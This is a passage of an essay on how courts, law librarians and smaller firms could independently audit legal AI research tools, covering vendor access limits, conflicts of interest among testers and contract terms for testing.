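A large firm can test a product before buying it. Magesh and colleagues mention that Paul Weiss, a firm with over $2 billion in annual revenue, evaluated Harvey internally but published no results or benchmarks. Smaller firms and self-represented people don't benefit from tests whose results stay private. Law librarians are well placed to run a shared test, since they know the databases and already teach lawyers to search them. A state court system could also pay for one audit for all its courts.

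Magesh and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, runs an ongoing published comparison of face recognition software, and that no similar body exists for legal AI. Vals AI comes closest, but it has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. This conflict of interest doesn't mean its results are wrong, but a body funded by courts and bar associations could avoid it, and could also refuse to let vendors withdraw after seeing their scores.

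Auditors can do little without access to the tool. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated queries, so the Stanford team pasted in every question by hand. Thomson Reuters gave the team access only after the first results appeared, though it supported third-party testing and proposed a consortium to develop shared benchmarks. Publicity helped the team get access, but a small court cannot rely on it.

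Buyers have the most influence before they sign. A contract could give them a test account, permission to run automated queries and publish the results, and notice before any change of model. Several courts could negotiate these terms together. If a vendor still refuses, the buyer can run a smaller test by hand during a trial period, though the 3-divided-by-n rule shows how little such a test can prove. A refusal leaves the buyer with no independent error rate, but it doesn't show that the product is bad, since vendors may worry about cost or unfair questions. Without an independent error rate, a court should not let its staff treat the absence of a warning from the tool as evidence that there is no problem.
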